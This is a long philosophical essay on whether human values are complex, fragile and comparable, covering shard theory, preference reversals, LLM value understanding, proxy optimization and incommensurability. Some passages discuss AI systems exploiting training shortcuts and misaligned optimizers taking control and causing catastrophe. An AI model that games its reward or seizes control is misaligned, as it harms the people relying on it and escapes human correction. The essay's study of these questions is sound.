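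Yudkowsky and the shard theorists both think that adults have many separate values, but they disagree about how much of the variety is inborn. Genes can build a taste receptor that responds to sugar. It is harder to see how they could make someone value friendship directly, because each brain has to learn the concept of a friend, and genes cannot specify where in the brain that concept will end up. According to shard theory, genes don't have to do this, because a few simple rewards and a general ability to learn are enough to produce such values.

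Twin studies seem to count against this, since they find that genetic differences explain part of the variation in people's attitudes, including political ones. Shard theorists can reply that genes may affect how people learn without containing the attitudes themselves. Mathematical skill, for example, is partly heritable, although our ancestors are very unlikely to have evolved a module for algebra. It is also unclear how much the argument about concepts proves. Genes build a working eye without containing a picture of the finished organ, and evolution might have found similarly indirect ways to shape values.

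If shard theory is right, a person's inborn drives may have a short description while their adult values have a long one, because the long description has to include much of what has happened to that person. Two people with the same inborn drives could then end up valuing different things. *Broad Picture of Human Values* tries to combine shard theory with the more hopeful view that a single aim connected with human flourishing stays the same across lifetimes and cultures, however much people's behaviour and stated preferences vary. The two views are compatible if "flourishing" is abstract enough, but an aim that abstract may settle very few disagreements about what to do.

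### Is inconsistency useful?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces values back to the first living cells, whose membranes let food in and kept poisons out. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, he describes values as "vicarious selectors", meaning that they stand in for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that could have killed it. Because any one selector is fallible, evolution kept adding others. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn bush, while sight and memory let it avoid the bush altogether. Humans are also guided by feelings, beliefs and social norms.

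Heylighen argues that these selectors never combine into a single utility function. People eat without restraint when they are hungry and remember that they want to lose weight when they are not. He calls such inconsistency "not a bug, but a feature", because each selector keeps the others from going to extremes, and one that has little influence now may be needed later. For example, someone walking towards something attractive will turn and run if a twig cracks behind them.

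This is a plausible account of why evolution would leave us with competing drives, but the examples don't show that people are inconsistent in the sense that matters for utility functions. Food is worth more to someone who is hungry, so a single utility function could rank eating above restraint before dinner and below it afterwards. It could also rank approaching above fleeing until the twig cracks, then reverse the order because the risk has changed. Even if competing drives helped our ancestors survive, a person torn between two of them may have good reason to wish they didn't conflict.

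Heylighen also argues that nobody could write down a complete utility function for the real world. Someone buying an ordinary product may care about its price, safety, elegance and sustainability, and about many other things they would never think to mention. Even with only 24 criteria, they would have to score the product on each and decide how much each counts. If the importance of one criterion depends on how well the product does on another, there are also 276 pairs to consider.

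His further argument, from the number of possible outcomes, does not show that human values are complex. With about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns, a game of chess can go in roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> ways, more than any computer could examine. But the rule for who has won can be stated in a few sentences. A goal can have a short description even when it is impossibly hard to work out how best to achieve it.

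### Preferences made on the spot

Some preferences are inconsistent even when nothing about the person's situation has changed. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked 173 students about pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier one gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The average payoffs are almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose between the bets in each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

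The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that people were being careless because no real money was involved. In 1979 they repeated the experiment with real payments for some participants. When participants chose the safer bet, they still put a higher price on the riskier one 56% of the time if they were playing for imaginary money and 70% of the time if the money was real.

Later work by Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990) suggests that most reversals happen because people overprice the riskier bet. People focus on the size of the prize when asked for a price in dollars, and on the chance of winning when asked to choose between bets. If so, many participants had no settled ranking of the two bets and worked one out when asked. The two bets are also nearly equal in value, so the wording of a question can easily change which one people prefer. When the options differ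 greatly, as with losing four dollars or losing a hand, few people would change their preference because they were asked for a price.

Preference reversals therefore complicate the case for the complexity thesis. A full description of what a person would say they prefer would have to include how each way of asking affects the answer, but most of that extra length would tell us nothing about what they value. This matters in practice to researchers who train AI systems. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on giving AI systems human values and reports that most never define values and instead rely heavily on preferences, which risks reducing complicated ideas to choices between two options.

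### Could reflection make values simple?

The evolutionary explanation is about what drives people's behavior, and people do not value everything that drives it. A complete description of someone's brain would include their tics and how easily they get addicted to gambling, but neither is one of their values. If our real values are the ones we would endorse after careful reflection, they could be simple even though our brains are complex, because we might discard most of what evolution and upbringing gave us and keep only a few principles.

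Boredom is a good test case for the claim that human values are complex. Most people would hate a future in which everyone enjoyed the same moment over and over, but people also sometimes wish they got bored less easily. Someone who asks why variety matters may find only a vague dislike of things that are too easy, or a wish to be seen as liking a challenge, and may decide that neither is worth keeping. Defenders of the claim answer that few people would willingly give up their sympathy for others or their wish not to be manipulated, and that these are no simpler than boredom. However, someone who wants simple values badly enough may be willing to give up even those.

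The values people reach through reflection can depend on where they start. A person who thinks morality ought to be simple will tend to treat a complicated intuition as a mistake, while another will treat it as a discovery. Both could reflect carefully and end up with very different values. If so, whether human values are simple might have a separate answer for each person, and the evolutionary explanation would not show that someone who sincerely endorses one simple principle is wrong about their own values.

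Defenders of complexity also doubt that the principles people call simple are simple. "Maximize pleasure" is only two words long, but a programmer implementing it would have to decide which physical processes count as pleasure, and whether a computer that stores a larger number in its reward register feels more pleasure. They would also have to decide whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice, whether to maximize total or average pleasure, and what to do if the universe is infinite. Utilitarians, who think we should produce as much well-being as possible, have argued about some of these questions for generations without agreeing on a precise theory.

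This is a good reason to distrust short slogans. But it does not support the evolutionary explanation in particular, because it suggests that any values precise enough to act on have long descriptions, even those of a pure pleasure maximizer. Some utilitarians may also have had little reason to be precise until people started thinking about programming their theory into machines.

Many of our values would probably survive reflection because they include a wish to keep them. Parents who love their children don't want to stop loving them, so they have a reason to reject any reasoning that would lead them to stop. A value that resists revision may still not deserve to survive, just as a stubborn belief can be false. But the simplicity objection holds only if people would give up nearly all such attachments after reflection, and its proponents offer little evidence for this. They are right, though,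 that a complicated brain does not prove that a person's considered values are complicated.

### Do language models know what we value?

Large language models, which learn to predict text from human writing, have added some new evidence to the dispute. Researchers at MIRI had long argued that because human values are complex, it would be hard to specify a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a person wishes for their mother to get out of a burning building, and a genie that takes the wish literally might throw her out of it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, usually understood what people meant and gave sensible answers to ethical questions. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett concluded from GPT-4 that developers would soon be able to ask such a model how good an outcome was and get answers about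 as reliable as an ordinary person's.

He claimed that MIRI had named two difficulties, specifying human values and getting a machine to pursue them, and that the first had turned out to be easier than expected. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about the answers, or that MIRI had expected machines never to understand people. Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what humans approve of. In his view, that information has to be in the machine's goals, not just in its model of the world. Since the information is complex, it is unlikely to end up in the goals by chance.

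Dynomight, a blogger, similarly separates getting an AI to know what we want from getting it to want that too, and doubts that progress on the first makes the second any easier. Another commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that "phone a stranger and ask what's good" is also a short program, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. But a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the situation, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision and have access to all its information. If the system can use human concepts directly, pointing it at the right ones may be easier than describing them from scratch, though it would still have to act on them.

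The success of language models is mixed evidence for the thesis that human values are complex. "Ask the model" is a short instruction, but it doesn't show that values have a short description, because following it requires a model containing billions of numbers learned from human writing. "Do what people want" is short in the same way, since following it requires people to consult. But language models also give sensible verdicts on cases that appear nowhere in their training text, which they couldn't do if values were like a record of coin tosses, where the first half doesn't help predict the second. What people value must therefore have a good deal of pattern, even if no simple principle captures it, and this weakens the argument from random strings.

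People still dispute whether understanding human values would lead a mind to hold them. In *Orthogonality*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine aliens who care about having a prime number of stones in their nests. They argue that the aliens would not stop caring about this if they became more intelligent, and that a mind could likewise understand kindness without valuing it. On another page, they accept that training on human text may give an AI human concepts and even some drives related to them, but they think these drives would be very unlikely to match what humans care about.

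Heylighen thinks language models do not separate knowledge from values in this way. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly condemn the killing, because the people who wrote its training text would have done so. For the same reason, a model is unlikely to respond to a request for help with a monstrous plan. He does not think the models value anything as living things do, and describes what they have as "acquired preferences".

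Heylighen's argument is plausible for familiar requests, but human writing also includes novels about murderers, and a good predictor of text must be able to continue those too. Which values the model acts on then depends on the prompt and on later training. That training often rewards results, and Heylighen describes how systems trained this way find unintended shortcuts. What a model has absorbed from text therefore does not determine what it will do when other behavior earns more reward.

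A model may also give the right verdicts for partly the wrong reasons. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models distinguish moral, grammatical and economic goodness, as humans do. They wrote sentences describing actions that ranged from very wrong to very good, then added increasing numbers of grammatical errors or mentioned an irrelevant object that was either cheap or expensive. Two groups of 67 English speakers rated the sentences for comparison. The researchers found that the models often mixed up the different kinds of goodness, both in their answers and in their internal activity.

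This doesn't refute Barnett, who asked only for judgement as good as an ordinary person's, since people make similar mistakes when they trust a stranger for being well dressed. But confusing good grammar with good conduct could have serious effects in a system that searches for the highest-scoring outcome it can find. The same confusion could go unnoticed in ordinary conversation, because considerate advice is usually written in correct sentences.

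## How much is lost if a value is left out?

Value fragility is the thesis that a future strongly optimized for slightly different values would be worth little by the original ones. Yudkowsky thinks human values are both complex and fragile. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless a system that has inherited human values in detail shapes it. Complexity alone doesn't make values fragile, because small mistakes can leave a complex thing mostly intact. A novel with a few words missing is still roughly the same novel, even though it takes far longer to describe than a phone number, which reaches the wrong person if one digit is changed.

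### Boredom, reality and consciousness

Yudkowsky imagines three minds that each have nearly all human values but lack one. The first has no sense of boredom, so it works out which experience is best and replays it forever. The second wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. The third doesn't value conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible, but he thinks a universe that nobody experiences might as well not exist. He claims that more than one omission would lose this much, but not that every omission would.

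Yudkowsky thinks greater intelligence would not make the first mind tire of repetition, just as it would not make his imagined aliens stop caring about prime numbers of stones. He also doesn't think every successful mind would have to get bored. An agent that doesn't know which of its options is best has a reason to try several, but after a while the likely gain is too small to justify more searching. Most possible agents would then settle on the best option they had found. Humans want novelty even when it doesn't help them find a better option.

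Another reply is that the future doesn't have to suit us, since strange beings might lead worthwhile lives that we could never understand. Yudkowsky says he would welcome such a future. But the wish for a galaxy of varied, conscious beings who enjoy their lives is itself a human value, and a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to fulfil it. The loss would be permanent if nobody who held that value had any power.

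The claim that a future aimed at something else would contain almost nothing we value needs further argument. Alex Turner, one of the shard theorists, argues that making the universe even decent by human standards takes resources, and that most other aims are better served by using those resources differently. This seems right for an agent that wants to use everything it can reach, but an agent that wanted a single paperclip would leave the rest of the universe alone.

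The three cases are not equally convincing. In his essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports that some of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or life in an experience machine. A hedonist would say the first two futures have lost nothing. Even someone who values variety might think an endlessly repeated moment of bliss is worth much less than a full life but much more than nothing. On most people's views, only the loss of consciousness destroys nearly all value.

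### Is an omission a small mistake?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, objects that these examples involve a special kind of small difference. Leaving out consciousness is like forgetting to mention nostrils when describing a face. A person listing facial features might forget them, but a system that has learned from many examples of faces makes different mistakes, and its output usually looks like a face. Grace expects a machine that learned human values from examples to get them slightly wrong too, but in ways that do much less damage.

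Nate Soares answered that he would be reassured when the most facelike image a system could find looked human. An image generator normally produces faces like those it has seen. Searching all possible images for the highest-scoring one is a harder test, because the search will find any image that the system wrongly rates above every real face. Grace's analogy supports her conclusion for systems that imitate good examples, but not necessarily for those that search for the best possible outcome.

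Grace also points out that a flawed set of values is most dangerous if a mind that has them takes control suddenly and can't be corrected. If machines gain influence gradually, the outcome depends largely on whether people can correct the errors faster than that influence grows. She adds that an imperfect future might still be a utopia, just not the one we would have chosen after thousands of years of thought.

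Turner thinks much of this debate was about an incomplete question. A wine glass is fragile if you drop it, but not if you leave it in the sun. Similarly, value fragility measures how sensitive the outcome is to a particular change, given what happens afterwards. Leaving variety out of a machine's values may be disastrous if the machine looks for the single best outcome, but harmless if it picks at random from many good ones. John Wentworth made a related point about the word "slightly", arguing that two outcomes that seem nearly the same to us may be far apart in a machine's representation of the world.

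### Why extreme optimization matters

Carlsmith defines value fragility in terms of two agents whose values still differ slightly after reflection. The claim is that a future optimized very intensely for one agent's values will, by default, be quite low in value by the other agent's values.

He separates this from the psychological claim that people who start with slightly different desires and convictions will end up with different values after reflection. Either claim could be true without the other. Nearly everyone might arrive at the same values, even if any slight departure from them would be disastrous. Or people might arrive at different values and still be very happy with one another's ideal futures. If both claims are true, your neighbour's ideal future would probably be worth little to you.

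Some values are clearly not fragile in this sense. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be satisfied by a future that another agent had filled with paperclips. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might not mind that future either, since paperclips don't suffer. And if an agent's wants are modest, another agent that cares even a little about satisfying them may set aside enough resources to do so.

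When two sets of values are fairly similar, how much is lost by optimizing for one instead of the other depends largely on how extreme the optimization is. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. In the "extremal" version of the law, two sets of values agree about familiar outcomes but may disagree about the unfamiliar ones that a powerful optimizer would search. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who observes that utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Taken to extremes, however, utilitarianism might have us fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might have us spend all our time singing songs of praise in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

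Carlsmith does not think this argument is airtight, because its defenders need to say when and why the agreement breaks down. The argument also applies to people as well as machines. It implies that two hedonists with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure should regard each other's ideal futures as nearly worthless, and that a person should worry about being changed by a book. Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximizer. If he is right, the argument must be limited to certain differences in values.

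### When a near match is not enough

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) makes part of the argument mathematical. In its first two models, people and an agent each assign every possible state of the world a number from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that the agent's numbers match the human ones to a specified degree. The agent then becomes more and more powerful, until it almost certainly brings about one of the states it ranks highest. Its values are "catastrophic" if this drives human value to the lowest level possible.

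In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People rate letting both trains go straight at 0.9, diverting one of them at 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which, and diverting both, which causes a crash, at 0. The agent agrees about the first three states but rates the crash at 1, so it will always crash the trains. The researchers prove that if there are finitely many states and people rate none of them as perfect, one such disagreement is enough to make the agent choose the worst state. If the states vary continuously, the agent's values can be catastrophic even if they differ from people's by more than a set amount in only an arbitrarily small share of states. The proof takes the human values and adds a very thin spike at the worst state.

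The spike is contrived, and Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that such values exist, not that training is likely to produce them. The loss also depends on the agent being badly wrong about a few states rather than slightly wrong about all of them. If its ratings were within 0.05 of the human ones everywhere, people would lose at most 0.1, because at worst it would overrate its favourite state by 0.05 and underrate the truly best one by 0.05. In their informal summary, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, the researchers accept that closeness everywhere rules out the worst cases, but doubt that anyone could guarantee it, since an error in one tiny region would violate it.

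Their third model is closer to Yudkowsky's cases. In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found conditions under which leaving out one thing people care about always leads to disaster. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) discusses when maximizing a proxy, a stand-in for the real values, is harmful. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth objected that a proxy can also include everything people care about in a simplified form. They show that such a proxy isn't necessarily safe, because the agent can weigh the items wrongly. For example, an agent running a restaurant might value both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, yet produce as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody.

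The amount of value lost when an agent weights values wrongly depends on which combinations of goods are possible. Suppose that friendship counts twice as much as knowledge, but an agent has the weights reversed. If a society can produce 100 units of the two goods in any combination, people would choose 100 of friendship, worth 200. The agent would choose 100 of knowledge, worth only 100 by human standards, so half the value is lost. Now suppose each good gets harder to produce the more of it there is, and the possible combinations lie within a quarter circle of radius 100. The agent would then choose a mixture, and people would lose only a fifth of the value.

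### Could a wonderful future still fall far short?

In the Forethought essay *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discuss a possibility that Grace raised, a future that is wonderful but not the best. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve, and "near-best" if it has at least 90%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Most of us would be delighted to hear that our descendants will live like this. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it could still contain a serious flaw that its inhabitants don't notice.

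If more happy lives make the world better, a civilization confined to one solar system misses nearly everything it could have achieved. A society might also choose the wrong theory of well-being. An advanced civilization could create beings that feel constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or autonomy. A hedonist might consider anything else a waste of resources, while an objective list theorist, who thinks several things are good for us in themselves, might think such beings had missed almost everything that makes life good. There may be no future that both regard as nearly ideal.

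There is some historical evidence that serious flaws are easy to miss. Societies that kept slaves or subjugated women often saw nothing wrong with this. Many moral views also imply that the present world is a catastrophe, although they disagree about why. Opponents of abortion point to over 70 million abortions a year, and people who care equally about everyone point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. These examples show that a society can be badly wrong, but they don't show that a richer and better informed society would be.

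### Adding or multiplying

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a simple model of how one flaw could spoil an otherwise good future. The model scores a future between 0 and 1 on several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and multiplies the scores to get its value. For example, a future that scores 0.8 on every factor has a value of 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.33, if there are five factors, and about 0.11 if there are ten. Averaging the scores would give 0.8 in both cases.

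In their own version, each score is independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and only about one future in a thousand is worth more than 0.48.

Some values combine by multiplication. Total well-being, for example, is the number of people times their average well-being, so a huge population whose lives are barely worth living might have little of it. Other goods seem to depend on each other. A world of happy and free but identical people lacks something important, as does a world of varied people engineered to be contented drones. The clearest example is Yudkowsky's civilization without consciousness, whose discoveries seem worthless for that reason.

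Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare the value of the future to personal wealth, which seems to depend on many factors that multiply. This is weaker support, because it concerns how causes combine to produce money, not how final values combine. They also imagine someone whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression, and suggest that this person's well-being may be closer to that of an average life than to that of the best lives. But depression also makes it harder to enjoy friends or work, so it may lower well-being by reducing other goods. Some goods also seem to add to each other rather than multiply. If an unspoiled forest is valuable for its own sake, it doesn't become worthless because people nearby lack freedom of speech. The most plausible view is probably that a few things, such as consciousness, multiply the value of the rest, and many others add to it.

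The model's results also depend on how finely we divide the values. If we split freedom, with a score of 0.8, into freedom of speech and freedom of movement at 0.8 each, its contribution falls to 0.64, although the future hasn't changed. The results also depend on whether the scores are independent, and a society wise enough to get one factor right would probably do well on others. If the five scores always rose and fell together, the average future would be worth 0.17 instead of 0.03, and 13% of futures would be worth more than 0.5, instead of less than 0.1%.

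Extinction has a value of zero, so if a future that scores 0.8 on five factors is worth only 0.33, we should give up that future for a one-in-three chance of a perfect one, with extinction otherwise. With ten factors, we should accept an 89% risk of extinction for the remaining chance of a perfect future. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that, for this sort of reason, their view isn't intuitively obvious. Anyone who would refuse such gambles has reason to think that imperfect futures lose less value than this.

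Critics object that scores between 0 and 1 leave out futures that are worse than nothing. Humanity might spread suffering wildlife to other planets, for example, or create vast numbers of miserable digital minds. Allowing negative scores isn't enough to fix the model, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so two terrible flaws would make a future good. The omission affects what people should do now. If no future can be worse than nothing, making humanity more powerful looks fairly safe, but if average well-being could be negative, a larger civilization might be much worse than a small one.

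### Fussy and easygoing views

Besides the multiplication argument, Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish between "fussy" and "easygoing" moral views. A view is fussy if it implies that mostly-great futures would be very unlikely, say below 1%, without serious efforts to bring about the best outcomes. On easygoing views, such futures are much more likely. The views differ mainly in how value grows as a civilization gets more resources. Bounded views put an upper limit on the value of a possible world, while unbounded views do not.

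| Moral view | What a mostly-great future requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded, with value proportional to resources | Nearly all reachable resources, put to nearly the best use | Fussy |
| Bounded, counting the whole universe | Much the same | Fussy |
| Bounded, counting only humanity's contribution, with limits applied to goods and bads separately | Almost nothing bad | Fussy |
| Bounded, counting only humanity's contribution, with bads subtracted from goods first | Enough good left over | Easygoing |

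About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on the unbounded view an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what is possible. Even a society that used every galaxy would fall far short if it put its resources to ordinary uses and the best uses are far better. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about what a distant civilization could do, though the range of possible experiences is probably much wider than what people have had so far.

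The unbounded view also implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people find this fanatical and conclude that value must have an upper limit. But if the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilizations, humanity can change the total only slightly. A short enough stretch of a curve is almost straight, so within that range value still grows roughly in proportion to resources.

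A limit on humanity's own contribution avoids this problem, but the result still depends on how the view treats bad things. Suppose that one star system of happy people takes us at least halfway to the limit on goods, and that the limit on bads works the same way. A civilization might then fill all 10<sup>22</sup> reachable stars with happy people except for one system full of misery. Its goods would come close to the limit, but the one miserable system would subtract at least half of that limit, so the future wouldn't be mostly great.

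Subtracting bads from goods before applying the limit makes the view easygoing, but it has a drawback. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled out the good in many other galaxies, the future would be no better than extinction, yet adding one utopia around a single star would make it mostly great. If the bads have no lower limit, the view may also favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

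People who judge a civilization by the proportion of lives that go well can also be easygoing, since one miserable system in 10<sup>22</sup> would barely affect their verdict. But judging by averages also has strange results. If everyone were in agony, creating more people in slightly milder agony would count as an improvement.

Someone unsure which of these views is right might average their verdicts. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine giving equal weight to three views: an unbounded one, on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, and two bounded ones, on which it is worth 0.8. The average is about 0.53, just above the threshold for a mostly-great future. But this assumes that the gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views, and comparing views is as difficult as comparing two people's utilities. The way the views are compared can reverse a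 decision. Suppose a safer plan offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. A riskier plan offers a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The riskier plan is far better than the safer one under one method of comparison, but far worse than extinction under another.

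## Can conflicting values within one person be compared?

Someone who has no doubts about morality can still find it hard to compare her own values. Joan, for example, is sure that her work and time with her father both matter. If a friend asks which is better overall, she might honestly answer that neither is better and that they aren't equally good. Some philosophers accept such answers as true, while others attribute them to ignorance or vague language.

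### Plural values and regret

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a 1958 Oxford lecture, Isaiah Berlin attacked the belief that all good things must be compatible in the end. He thought that liberty and equality are both worth having for their own sake, and that more of one often means less of the other. A society may be right to restrict the strong to protect the weak, but it gives up some liberty in doing so, and calling the result a higher kind of liberty hides that loss.

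According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, pluralism alone doesn't imply that values lack a common measure. Someone can have several final values and still know how much of one she would give up for another. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) therefore reads more into Berlin's pluralism than it implies. It takes his point to be that there are no correct weights for our values, and concludes that no consistent utility function could represent them completely. Conversely, monism doesn't guarantee a common measure. If Mill was right that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, even a hedonist might be unable to compare two of them.

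In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Bernard Williams argued that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. Someone who finds that two of her beliefs conflict can give one up without missing it, but if two desires conflict, the one she doesn't act on may survive as regret. Joan might stay with her father, remain certain that she was right, and still reasonably feel that she has lost something. Pluralists take this as evidence that there is more than one value. Nobody who swaps a ten-dollar bill for a twenty regrets the ten, because the twenty buys everything the ten would have bought. If all value were of one kind, they argue, choosing the better option should also leave no regret.

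A monist can reply that it makes sense to regret losing a quantity of a single good. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients who need it. The first would live twenty more years with it and the second ten, so she treats the first. Only years of life are at stake, but she has good reason to regret the loss of the second patient's ten years, because the first patient's twenty don't include them. A hedonist can say the same about Joan, whose evenings with her father won't give her the particular pleasures of the work she gave up. James Griffin calls this feature of losses "irreplaceability". Someone who clearly prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate may still miss the chocolate.

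I think the monist's reply succeeds. Regret shows that what a person gained doesn't include what she lost, but that can be true even when both are amounts of the same good. Regret is also weak evidence of whether options can be compared, since the doctor knows which of her options is better.

### Incommensurable or incomparable?

Two values are incommensurable if they have no common measure. We may still be able to rank options that involve them, just as someone can be sure oatmeal is a better breakfast than cereal without being able to say how much better. Two options are incomparable if no comparison holds between them. But many philosophers call options "incommensurable" whenever neither is better and they aren't equally good. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls these "hard cases", a term that leaves open whether the options are really incomparable.

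Joseph Raz thinks that refusing to compare is sometimes part of valuing something. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. According to Raz, they needn't believe that companionship is worth more than money. Refusing to treat the two as exchangeable is part of what makes someone capable of companionship, and a person who takes the money has chosen a different kind of life, which isn't irrational. Chang objects that whether two things are incommensurable would then depend on which social conventions a person follows. It is also unclear how much the indignation proves, because many devoted spouses accept well-paid work far from home. People may object to the offer because it is insulting rather than because they can't compare companionship with money.

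### The small-improvement argument

The main argument that some options really are neither better, worse nor equally good uses a choice between careers. In Raz's version, a person could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. With a detail from Chang, the argument goes as follows:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the same career without it.
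3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is still not better than the musical one.
4. So the two careers were not equally good to begin with. If they had been, anything better than one would also have been better than the other.

Donald Regan and others object that we may not know enough to tell which career is better. Chang answers with a case where ignorance is unlikely, because the only question is how two drinks taste to you. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. A sceptic can accept this example and still say that careers are different, because people are often wrong about which career would be better for them.

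Chang therefore gives a second version that doesn't rely on anyone's judgement of a particular pair. In it, a legal career at first pays so badly that it is clearly worse than the musical one, and its pay rises a dollar at a time until it is clearly better. It is hard to believe that a single dollar could turn the worse career into the better one, so at some level of pay the legal career must be neither better nor worse. The careers can't be equally good at that level, because then fifty cents more would make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and a single dollar would be enough to turn the worse career into the better one.

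The weak point is the premise about a single dollar. It resembles the premise that one hair can't make the difference between bald and not bald, which leads to the absurd conclusion that a man with a full head of hair is bald. Philosophers call such arguments sorites arguments. Chang denies that hers is one, but the resemblance is a reason to take vagueness seriously as an explanation.

### Incomparability, parity or vagueness

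| Reading | Which of "better", "worse" and "equally good" is true of the two careers? |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | One of them, but we don't know which |
| Incomparability | None of them, and no other comparison holds |
| Parity | None of them, but a fourth kind of comparison holds |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which |

If a choice is justified only when the chosen option is at least as good as the others, incomparability would leave Joan unable to justify either choice. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a weaker standard, which requires only that no other option is better. Raz similarly thinks that a person with good reasons for each of two incomparable options may choose either.

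Chang believes that a justified choice needs some comparison, and that in many hard cases there is one. In her example, Mozart was neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they were too different to be equally creative. Chang imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a hopeless one called Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang argues that such a small difference between one sculptor and the next can't determine whether Mozart is comparable with them. If so, we can work back up the series and conclude that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Since none of the usual three relations (more, less or equally creative) holds between them, there must be a fourth, which she calls being "on a par".

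Boot rejects Chang's principle that a small difference can't produce incomparability. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that if "comparable" is vague, Chang's argument is probably another sorites, but if it is precise, there may be a sharp point in the series where comparability ends, and anyone who believes in incomparability has no reason to accept the principle. This seems a serious problem, because the principle is plausible mainly when we look at one step at a time.

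John Broome defends the vagueness reading in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection on incommensurability. He compares a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. The colours near pure red are definitely redder than the orange, and those near bluish purple definitely aren't. Some colours in between are borderline, because our concept of redness doesn't settle whether they are redder than the orange. We could make "redder" precise in many ways, and a colour is definitely redder only if it is redder on all of them. The same may be true of "better". If so, an extra $1,000 fails to make law better than music for the same reason that a borderline purple can become slightly redder and remain borderline.

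Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, objects that we can settle a vague question by stipulation. If it is unclear whether a man is bald, we can decide where to draw the line. But if Joan decides to call staying "better", she still doesn't know whether she should stay. Some philosophers reply that the question only feels open because so much is at stake. Chang answers that such questions stay open even when little is at stake, as when a teacher judges which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. A defender of the view that hard cases are vague could say that we are right to resist choosing a precise meaning for "better" arbitrarily, because that choice commits us to acting on it, unlike a choice about "bald".

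Broome also argues formally that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability, but his argument relies on a disputed "collapsing principle". Elson argues in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* that this principle implies a contradiction if there are any borderline cases. Elson still defends the vagueness reading in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, because it can explain most of what is puzzling about hard cases without the principle. Vagueness is also a simpler explanation than parity, because everyone already accepts that ordinary words have borderline cases, whereas parity is a new relation that we would need independent reason to believe in.

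### Losing by permissible swaps

If a person may choose either option in a hard case, a series of permissible choices can leave her with something she ranks lower than what she started with. Suppose a woman turns down a legal career and becomes a clarinettist.

1. Someone offers her a legal career slightly worse than the one she turned down. It is neither better nor worse than her musical career, so she may accept, and she does.
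2. She then gets the chance to swap this for a musical career slightly worse than her first. This is another hard case, so again she may accept.
3. She now has a worse musical career and would pay a small fee to have the original back.

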